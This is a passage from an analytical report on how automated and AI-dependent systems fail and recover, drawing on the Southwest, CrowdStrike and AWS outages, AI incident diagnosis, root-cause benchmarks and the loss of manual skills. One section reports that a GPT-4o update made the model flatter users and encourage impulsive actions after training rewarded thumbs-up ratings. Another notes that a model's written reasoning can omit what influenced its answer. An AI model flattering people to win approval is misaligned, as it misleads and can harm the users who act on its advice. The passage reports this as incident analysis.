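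Savalia argues that data centre companies copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of protective devices now respond to a disturbance in the same way. Inside each building, the switch to backup power looks like a success because the computers keep running, but the grid has to absorb the combined loss of demand. Losing demand raises frequency and voltage, and Spain's collapse showed how dangerous rising voltage can be where power plants disconnect easily and voltage control is weak. The Virginia events don't show that data centres have come close to causing such a collapse, but the amount of demand lost doubled in two years.

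These disconnections are becoming a regular problem. According to Savalia, NERC counted two events in 2025 that each disconnected more than 1,000 MW, along with many smaller ones. Texas introduced rules in August 2026 that require large computing sites to stay connected through specified disturbances. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to file its first standards for such sites by the end of 2026.

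Data centres that stay connected during a disturbance expose their equipment to more of it, and some existing sites cannot stay connected without new equipment. Operators also have to control how quickly sites return, because thousands of megawatts of demand reconnecting at once could cause a second disturbance. The Texas rules therefore also cover the return to normal operation.

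## Failures in logistics, transport and shared computing services

Stock, spare vehicles and slack in the timetable give freight and passenger networks buffers that a power grid largely lacks. These buffers cost money even when nothing is going wrong, so companies always have a reason to cut them.

### How buffers buy time

Suppose two depots each send out 50 pallets an hour, day and night, and normally receive the same number. One holds two days of stock, or 2,400 pallets. The other works "just in time", with deliveries arriving shortly before it needs them, and holds four hours of stock, or 200 pallets. A software failure then stops deliveries to both for 12 hours.

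The first depot sends out 600 pallets from stock and has 1,800 left. Its customers notice nothing, and the engineers could have taken another 36 hours to finish the repair. The second depot runs out of stock after four hours, and by the end of the outage it owes its customers 400 pallets.

Catching up takes much longer than the outage did. If suppliers can send at most 55 pallets an hour, only five of those can go toward the backlog, and the second depot needs 80 hours to clear it. The 12-hour failure therefore disrupts its deliveries for 88 hours. The first depot needs 120 hours to refill its shelves, but its customers get their goods on time throughout.

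Slack in a timetable similarly keeps delays from spreading. An aircraft that needs 35 minutes between flights but has 45 in the schedule can make up ten minutes at every stop, so a half-hour delay disappears after three stops. If the schedule allows only 35, the aircraft runs half an hour late all day and delays anyone connecting from it. Scheduling software can find spare minutes and idle trucks more thoroughly than a human planner, and if its designers set it only to minimise cost, it will remove them.

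Besides their cost, large buffers can delay the discovery of a failure. The depot with two days of stock could lose a supplier in the morning and not notice until the next day, unless someone watches incoming deliveries as well as the shelves.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A winter storm hit every US airline just before Christmas 2022, but the disruption lasted much longer at Southwest. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

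In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), described to a Senate committee how the disruption spread. Southwest's crews generally work three-day assignments across the network. If a crew can't start in Denver on Thursday, its flights from other cities on Friday and Saturday may have an aircraft and passengers but no pilots. Between 21 and 23 December, the storm forced Southwest to cancel almost all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews start their assignments.

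Southwest had buffers, in that it cancelled some flights in advance and called on reserve crews from other cities. But the storm was worse than forecast and moved east, and the airline began cancelling flights shortly before departure, so its schedulers had to keep redoing their work. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same committee that, to save money, managers had also used up reserve pilots before calling for overtime volunteers.

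Southwest Airlines told investors that its crew software could repair a crew member's schedule only until that person's next assignment began. After that, a scheduler had to do it by hand. This was slower, so each schedule that missed the deadline made the others wait longer. Without current schedules, the software could not assign crews to the flights that lacked them. Crews phoned in to report where they were, and Murray said some spent hours on hold. The union counted 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day travelling as passengers instead of flying.

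By 24 December the crew schedulers could no longer keep up. On 26 December Southwest decided to cut its schedule until they could. For three days it ran about 1,500 flights a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, while it moved crews and aircraft to where it needed them. The cuts allowed it to resume a full schedule on 30 December, but they accounted for roughly 7,500 of the cancelled flights.

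The two sides disagree about the cause. Watterson stressed that the software never stopped working and that the number of changes overwhelmed the people using it. Murray blamed years of underinvestment, noting that other airlines had used the same crew product through the storm without trouble and that Southwest had suffered a similar breakdown in October 2021. He also said that the program for rerouting aircraft largely ignored crews, so its plans could conflict with the crew software's. The union had its own quarrel with management, but the airline's review supports part of the union's case, since it lists manual processes that could not keep pace with the cancellations among the root causes (Southwest Airlines, 2023).

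### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

Southwest's failure took days to develop, whereas a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in little more than an hour. Doan and Day (2024) put the number of crashed computers at 8.5 million in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks from inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can bring down the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July the company released a file of new rules for spotting attacks, and that it withdrew the file at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the file disabled an average of nearly 110,000 machines a minute.

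CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one new rule needed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the last one, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules and the company's test rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never had to look there. A program that checked new files before release missed the problem because it was written as if Falcon would supply all 21.

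CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself gradually, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent rule files to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. Staying a version behind therefore did not delay the file that caused the damage. The company has since begun releasing rule files in stages too.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. It did little for those that crashed whenever they started, because they could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Staff initially had to repair them by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods only on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, close to the normal level. Those figures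 include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had been repaired.

Repairing the computers did not always restore the business that depended on them. Most US airlines affected by the update were running almost normally by Monday 22 July, as Fortune (2024) reported, but Delta was not. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*. Delta told customers that one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. This resembled the failure at Southwest. Delta's flights that weekend were more than 90 percent full, which left few spare seats for stranded passengers. Delta (2024) announced a return to normal on Wednesday 24 July. By then it had cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The CrowdStrike outage had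 an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say*.

### The Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two of its own automatic processes interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. One AWS program regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three others, called enactors, copy them into the directory. The three work independently so that the directory stays current if one of them fails. That night the arrangement went wrong in four steps:

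1. One enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while copying it.
2. A second enactor copied a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second enactor deleted that old list, which was now the one in use.

At 11:48 p.m. the directory had no addresses left for DynamoDB in northern Virginia, and new connections to it failed at once. The empty entry also stopped all three enactors from making further updates, so people had to repair it. This was the kind of interactive complexity Perrow described, because AWS had added the extra enactors for safety and each one worked as designed.

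Engineers traced the problem to the directory in 50 minutes. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again within another 15 minutes. If the failure had ended there, it would have lasted less than three hours.

#### Overload during recovery

The outage also disrupted how AWS manages its physical servers. It does this through temporary "leases", which a control system renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases expired across the region. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on hardware without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the control system tried to renew all the expired leases, but the requests timed out faster than it could complete them.

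An overloaded system can get stuck processing requests that have already expired. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 20,000 arrive together, it completes the first 5,000 in time. It then spends 15 minutes on the expired requests, while the requests sent to replace them wait at the back of the queue and expire too. If engineers admit only 5,000 at a time, the system finishes all 20,000 in 20 minutes.

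AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted parts of the control system to clear its queues. The system had renewed every lease by 5:28.

New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog in another system delayed their network settings until 10:36. Automatic health checks found some of these servers unreachable and took them out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that removed working capacity as well. Engineers switched that response off at 9:36.

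AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m., but it did not restore the last affected data-warehouse clusters until 4:05 the next morning. Its customer support site had also failed. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

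### Stopping compared with restoring

| | Southwest, 2022 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to spread** | About three days, from the storm to the collapse of crew scheduling | Up to 78 minutes | Immediate for new database connections, hours for other services |
| **Time to diagnose** | Up to two days after the collapse | Less than 78 minutes to identify the file | 50 minutes |
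| **Time to stop** | About three days after the collapse | 78 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| **Further time to restore** | Three days | More than five days to reach 97 percent, more than ten to reach 99 percent | About 12 hours for most services, 26 for the last |

Southwest's diagnosis time is an estimate, since it is unclear when managers understood that a reset was necessary. At Southwest, restoring service took about as long as stopping the failure, but at CrowdStrike and AWS it took several times longer. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file centrally, but its customers had to repair their computers individually. AWS had to restart its services in sequence, and each had a backlog when it came back.

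Southwest and AWS both got stuck because work went out of date while it waited, so trying harder to catch up put them further behind. Both recovered by taking on less work, which at Southwest meant cancelling flights. To recover quickly from such a failure, a company needs a way to turn work away and needs to decide beforehand whose work to refuse.

A buffer also has to last until service returns, which can be long after engineers have corrected the original fault. Suppose the just-in-time depot had an ordering system that needed to start new AWS servers that night. Its four hours of stock would have outlasted the database failure, but AWS could not start servers normally for almost 11 hours. The depot with two days of stock would not have run out.

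### How much AI runs logistics

None of these failures is known to have started with a machine-learning component. CrowdStrike's Falcon contains machine-learning models, but the company says the faulty rules were separate from them.

Surveys suggest that AI is less common in logistics than in office work. About 20 percent of US businesses were using AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked about 117,000 businesses what they used it for. Among those with AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, while distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common uses. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses the same national survey and lists transport among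 the sectors with lower AI use. In Europe, fewer than 16 percent of firms used AI in every sector except information and professional services, according to somewhat older figures in IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies*.

These figures could understate how much freight depends on AI, because they count firms, and a few large carriers can move more goods than thousands of small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18 percent of US firms, but at 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. Managers may also disagree about whether route-planning software counts as AI, since much of it relies on older mathematical methods.

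There is little evidence on how often AI plans routes, orders stock or dispatches vehicles without a person's approval, which is what matters most for correction. The surveys measure only use, so they can't show how often such systems go wrong or how long companies take to notice.

Better automation might have helped Southwest in December 2022. Its supplier has since upgraded the crew software to work through a backlog of broken schedules, and a learned component might do that even faster. But either would have required data on where the crews were, and much of that information had not reached the airline because crew members were on hold trying to report it by phone.

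## Diagnosing failures in learned components

At Knight Capital, an engineer who opened the right file on the right server could have found the fault by reading the old code and seeing that nothing in it would stop the orders. A learned component has no such file, because its behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, which a training program adjusted until the outputs scored well. Engineers can inspect every number and still not know why a model gave a bad answer.

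Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer now and a bad one a minute later, even though nothing has broken. A model's behaviour also depends on data and context. For example, an unchanged model that forecasts electricity demand can become inaccurate after years of good forecasts because many households have installed solar panels.

Firms often don't control the components they use. The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, a forum on AI with banks, insurers and technology companies. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members discussed how little firms may know about their suppliers' models and update schedules, and how updates often arrive at short notice. A bank could spend hours searching its own systems for the cause of a failure that came from a supplier's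 change.

### A diagnosis step by step

Suppose a freight company uses a language model to read delivery instructions, and drivers start complaining about wrong addresses. The company first has to find out whether the model has got worse or the complaints are due to chance. If the model normally misreads 10 percent of instructions and now misreads 12 percent, staff have to check about 1,900 instructions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the error rate has doubled to 20 percent, fewer than 100 are enough.

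Next, the engineers try to reproduce the failure. They need the exact instruction, the version of the model, its settings and any other text it received. They also have to run the same input many times, because the model may fail on only some runs.

Engineers then try to isolate the cause by undoing one recent change at a time. They might go back to an older model, restore the previous wording of the prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request), or move the work to another server. Ten recent changes require ten tests. But if either of two changes would cause the errors by itself, the errors stop only when both are undone together, and ten changes make 45 pairs to test.

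Finally, the engineers correct the suspected cause and run another large batch of instructions to check that the error rate returns to 10 percent. They don't have to explain what happened inside the model, because knowing which change made it worse is usually enough.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models, which at first looked like normal variation. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, and at its peak it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a wrong setting that corrupted the output. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and it disrupted the step in which a model shortlists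 its most likely next words. Because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

Anthropic's engineers had to find each fault before they could correct it. Going back to an older model would not have helped, because the models were not the problem. The first fault began on 5 August, and the company had identified all the causes by 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The developer news site FAUN.dev reports that Anthropic first corrected the routing on 4 September but did not finish doing so on Amazon's cloud platform until 18 September.

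None of these faults were in anything a model had learned, so we can learn little from the episode about how long it takes to explain learned behaviour. But ordinary software faults went undiagnosed for weeks because people expect a language model's answers to vary.

OpenAI's failure that spring did lie in what a model had learned. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles the interactions Perrow described, although here it happened during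 training.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Its release process did not include a test for flattery.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That Friday, the company still had only an "early assessment" of the cause.

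| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault begins** | 5 August | 24 April |
| **Company recognises a problem** | By early September | 27 April |
| **First remedy** | 2 September | 27 April |
| **Explanation** | 12 September | Still preliminary on 2 May |
| **Last remedy complete** | 18 September | About 29 April |

OpenAI could act without an explanation for the failure because it knew when the trouble had started and still had a version that worked acceptably. But it was quick only compared with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Restoring the old model could not undo the effects of advice that someone had already followed. Taking three days to notice a fault would be far too long for a component that traded shares or controlled the voltage on a power grid.

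### How well AI finds the cause

The main argument that diagnosis will not remain slow is that AI systems can now do much of it in minutes. The evidence comes from root-cause benchmarks, in which an AI agent must use the records of a software failure to identify its cause.

Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that diagnose software failures, a kind of product the company sells. Each of the 36 scenarios gives the agent a snapshot of an incident and a list of recent code changes, with more than 300 changes in the largest. The agent has to name the change that caused the incident or answer that none did. To make this harder, the designers planted harmless changes just before the trouble began. In some scenarios they also scrambled the clocks or kept only 1 percent of the records that trace requests between services.

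In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right in all 108 trials. Across the 34 models tested, the average time per scenario ranged from under a minute to about 15 minutes, and a run cost 23 cents on average. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes searching for their fault. Edge Delta has a commercial interest in such results, but has published the benchmark so others can run it.

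Scores are much lower when the agent has no list of possible causes. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent has to name the components at fault. It scores zero if it misses any of them, and it loses credit for each component it wrongly names. If two components are at fault and the agent names both, along with two that are not, it scores 50 percent.

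The best model scored 47 percent in May. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra, which had a perfect score on Edge Delta's benchmark, was not in the top three. The gap between the two benchmarks therefore probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. The published rankings include no human engineers, so readers can't tell from them whether a person would score above or below 56 percent.

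Scores have also risen on OpenRCA, an older benchmark of 335 failures in three companies' systems. For each case, the agent has to name one or more of the faulty component, the reason for the failure and the time it began. The best agent solved 11.34 percent of cases in January 2025, according to Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), while LLM Stats' *OpenRCA Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9 percent.

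#### Where the agents go wrong

Agents sometimes consider the true cause of a failure and then reject it. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Plus considered the true cause in at least 96 percent of its investigations. Even with the most accurate set of tools, it chose the wrong cause 16.4 percent of the time. It also tended to name a fault after its most prominent symptom. *CTBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in an agent working on telecom networks. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, failed 66 of 126 tasks, often after running the right commands and seeing useful evidence.

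Asking a second AI may not help much. An agent using a different model also failed 60 of the 66 tasks that the GPT-5.5 agent failed. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 49 of those failures.

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Fang, Yang and colleagues built OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 failures that records the path from each cause to its symptoms. According to the summary of the results in *DataTrace* (2026), a large share of the correct answers were not properly grounded in the evidence. During an incident, engineers don't know the correct answer, so they have to check the agent's reasoning before they rely on it, which takes some of the time the agent saved.

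Diagnosis also depends heavily on knowledge of the particular system. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, used the known answers from one OpenRCA deployment to write rules for telling its faults apart. With these rules, an agent working on a second, similar deployment fully solved 35.9 percent of cases, up from 14.1 percent. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited results for 11 subsystems and found that the method with the best overall score may not be the best one for a particular system. A company therefore can't assume that a method with a high benchmark score will work as well on its own network, especially for a combination of failures it has never seen.

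### What stays slow

Root-cause benchmarks begin after someone has noticed the failure and worked out roughly when it happened. OpenRCA, for instance, gives the agent the correct half-hour of records. At Anthropic in 2025, noticing a failure and working out roughly when it happened took about a month. The benchmarks also cover faults in ordinary software and networks, so they don't measure how well an AI can explain why another model has learned to flatter people.

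A more recent failure at Anthropic gives a better idea of how much time AI could save. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of thinking the models did before answering.
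- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete a model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then happened again at every turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things.
- On 16 April it told the models to write shorter answers, which made their code worse.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation. The bug was hard to find because two unrelated experiments kept it from appearing in the company's own tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after its release. Instant diagnosis would have cut those 15 days roughly in half.

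AI might have been more useful before release, when catching the bug would have prevented the incident. Anthropic later had its models review the code change that contained the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This test was easier than everyday review because Anthropic already knew the change was faulty. Anthropic also did not report how often the reviewer raised false alarms.

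Outsiders can also help diagnose failures. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic said that users' reports made it possible to identify the faults. However, users can only report a failure once it is already doing harm.

Some failures are not visible from inside any one firm. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the AI Consortium's June meeting, members warned that similar errors could build up gradually across many firms and become apparent only when someone compared them. A faster diagnostic agent at one bank would miss this pattern, because the evidence would be spread across its competitors.

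### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. Its tools let researchers look for internal features that were active when a model produced a sentence, then suppress one to see whether the output changes. A team that has already prepared these tools for that model might get a useful clue within hours.

However, a clue about one answer is not enough to diagnose a failure. The AI Consortium distinguishes local explanations of a single output from global explanations of a system's overall behaviour. During an incident, engineers mostly need to know how many other outputs are wrong and whether the next ones will be. They can usually learn that faster by testing the model on many inputs. Neither OpenAI's account of the flattery nor Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults mentions interpretability tools. Anthropic found the harmful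 instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and measuring the effect.

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't examine the model's internals. It may be able to read the reasoning the model writes before answering, and one consortium member suggested that tracking this reasoning could be helpful. But the written reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, so engineers should treat it as a lead to check.

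### Acting before the cause is known

Rolling back, or restoring an earlier version, can replace diagnosis if a recent change caused the failure, the earlier version still works, and nothing else has come to depend on the new one. The earlier version must also be available, and a firm that rents a model can't return to it if the supplier no longer offers it.

A rollback is often a good bet even when nobody is sure it will work. Suppose a failure costs $1 million an hour, diagnosis takes four hours, and a rollback takes half an hour and has a 70 percent chance of ending the failure. Diagnosing first costs $4 million, ignoring the time needed for the repair. Trying the rollback first costs half a million, plus a 30 percent chance of paying for the four-hour diagnosis as well:

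0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = $1.7 million on average

Diagnosing first can be cheaper if a failed rollback makes things worse. If a failed rollback multiplies the rate of loss by m, the average cost of trying a rollback first becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 × m million dollars, which is more than the cost of diagnosing first once m exceeds about 2.9. Knight's attempted fix spread the old code from one server to all eight, and with m equal to 8 the rollback would cost $10.1 million on average. The calculation assumes that the team can't quickly undo a bad rollback. Trying one is much less risky if the team can undo it quickly and watches the losses closely enough to notice the problem.

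Acting without a diagnosis is most dangerous when the visible symptom isn't the main threat. Spain's grid operators, for example, damped power swings in ways that raised the voltage, which was the greater danger. Acting without a diagnosis can also fail when conditions have changed since the model was trained. If solar panels have made a demand forecast wrong, rolling back to an older version of the model probably won't correct it and may make it worse.

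Switching the component off avoids having to decide which version to trust, but other services may depend on it. Some AI Consortium members raised the case of a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also impedes payments across the financial system.

### Preparing the diagnosis in advance

One of the consortium's working groups looked at novel uses of AI for which a firm's usual controls might not fit. It proposed a four-step scheme for failures, which the freight company could apply like this:

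1. **Identify the type of failure.** The model is misreading addresses, which is different from being unavailable.
2. **Detect it from observable signals.** Returned parcels increase, or the model makes more mistakes on a few hundred test instructions that the company runs every hour.
3. **Decide on the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis.** The company needs to know when the errors began and whether they affect every version of the model.
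4. **Contain it with controls prepared beforehand.** If the errors began with an update, the company restores the previous version. Otherwise it sends the instructions to staff.

The third step saves the most time. If the company has only two controls, its engineers need just enough evidence to choose between them, and they can look for the full explanation after the parcels are moving again. They also know in advance which records to keep.

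The working group's members proposed the scheme, which is not Bank policy. It works best for failures that someone has anticipated, so it helps least in a system accident. The group noticed that different kinds of novel AI systems failed in similar ways, so a fairly short list of types might cover many of these failures. For the rest, a firm needs a default control that depends only on the harm, much like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants. The freight company might stop using the model whenever returned parcels pass a set level. It would then need enough people who can still read and enter the instructions by hand.

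## When people can no longer take over by hand

Manual fallback is people's ability to carry on essential work when an automated system is down. A freight company, for example, would need enough people with the right skills, as well as working equipment and records. Its staff would also need to know the current state of deliveries, such as which parcels are already on a truck. A company can lose any of these without noticing, because it rarely needs them while the automation works.

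### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without the practice that routine work used to provide.

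Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years only monitoring may have lost this skill. They then have to wait for each reading before making the next adjustment, and can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their last correction.

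People also get worse at diagnosing problems, because they forget knowledge they don't use and learn how a process behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge described a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer pay close attention to a display on which little happens. An alarm can reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to notice that theirs had failed. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

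Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written 30 years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off.

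The pilots had more trouble with faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give wrong readings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar ones.

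This was a small study, and it had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much they had forgotten. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) compared a larger sample of 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies are compatible, since Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, and a pilot can lose precision without making one.

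Pilots may also misjudge their own skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but they performed every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. An airline therefore can't rely on its crews' own judgment of whether they can take over by hand.

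### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of performance is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the tool only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before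 the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) when working without it afterwards. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The fall may have other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

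*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients examined before the change differed from those examined after it, and that two other measures did not fall significantly. The second objection is weaker for adenomas per examination, which fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more to patients, did not change.

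A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
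|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, also found no decline. It analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the rooms without AI held steady. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over so long a period, which could hide a loss of skill.

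Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The doctors they studied had stopped using the tool altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the effect is temporary, the Polish result is more relevant to outages, because an outage takes a tool away from people who are still used to having it. But it is also less certain, because the Polish team did not control for workload.

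Randomised experiments outside medicine show that even brief AI help can weaken unaided work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions with or without an AI assistant for about 15 minutes, then removed the assistant without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. Those who had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent. The participants were practising a school skill for a small payment, so the result is weak evidence of how fast professionals lose established skills.

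### Losing track of the current state

Even a skilled person who takes over suddenly may not know what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Operators who have only been monitoring need similar time when they take over, which adds to the time a correction takes. If they have only ten minutes to recover the plant, they have to act before they understand its condition.

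Casner and colleagues saw this problem when they asked their pilots to navigate without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more errors, which suggests that some had stopped following the flight closely once a computer could do it for them.

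### Hospitals and an airline working by hand

Hospitals have often had to work on paper in recent years, mostly because of cyberattacks. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a count that the Health Management Academy compiled from news reports and announcements. AI did not cause these outages, but a hospital that loses its computers faces much the same problem whatever the cause.

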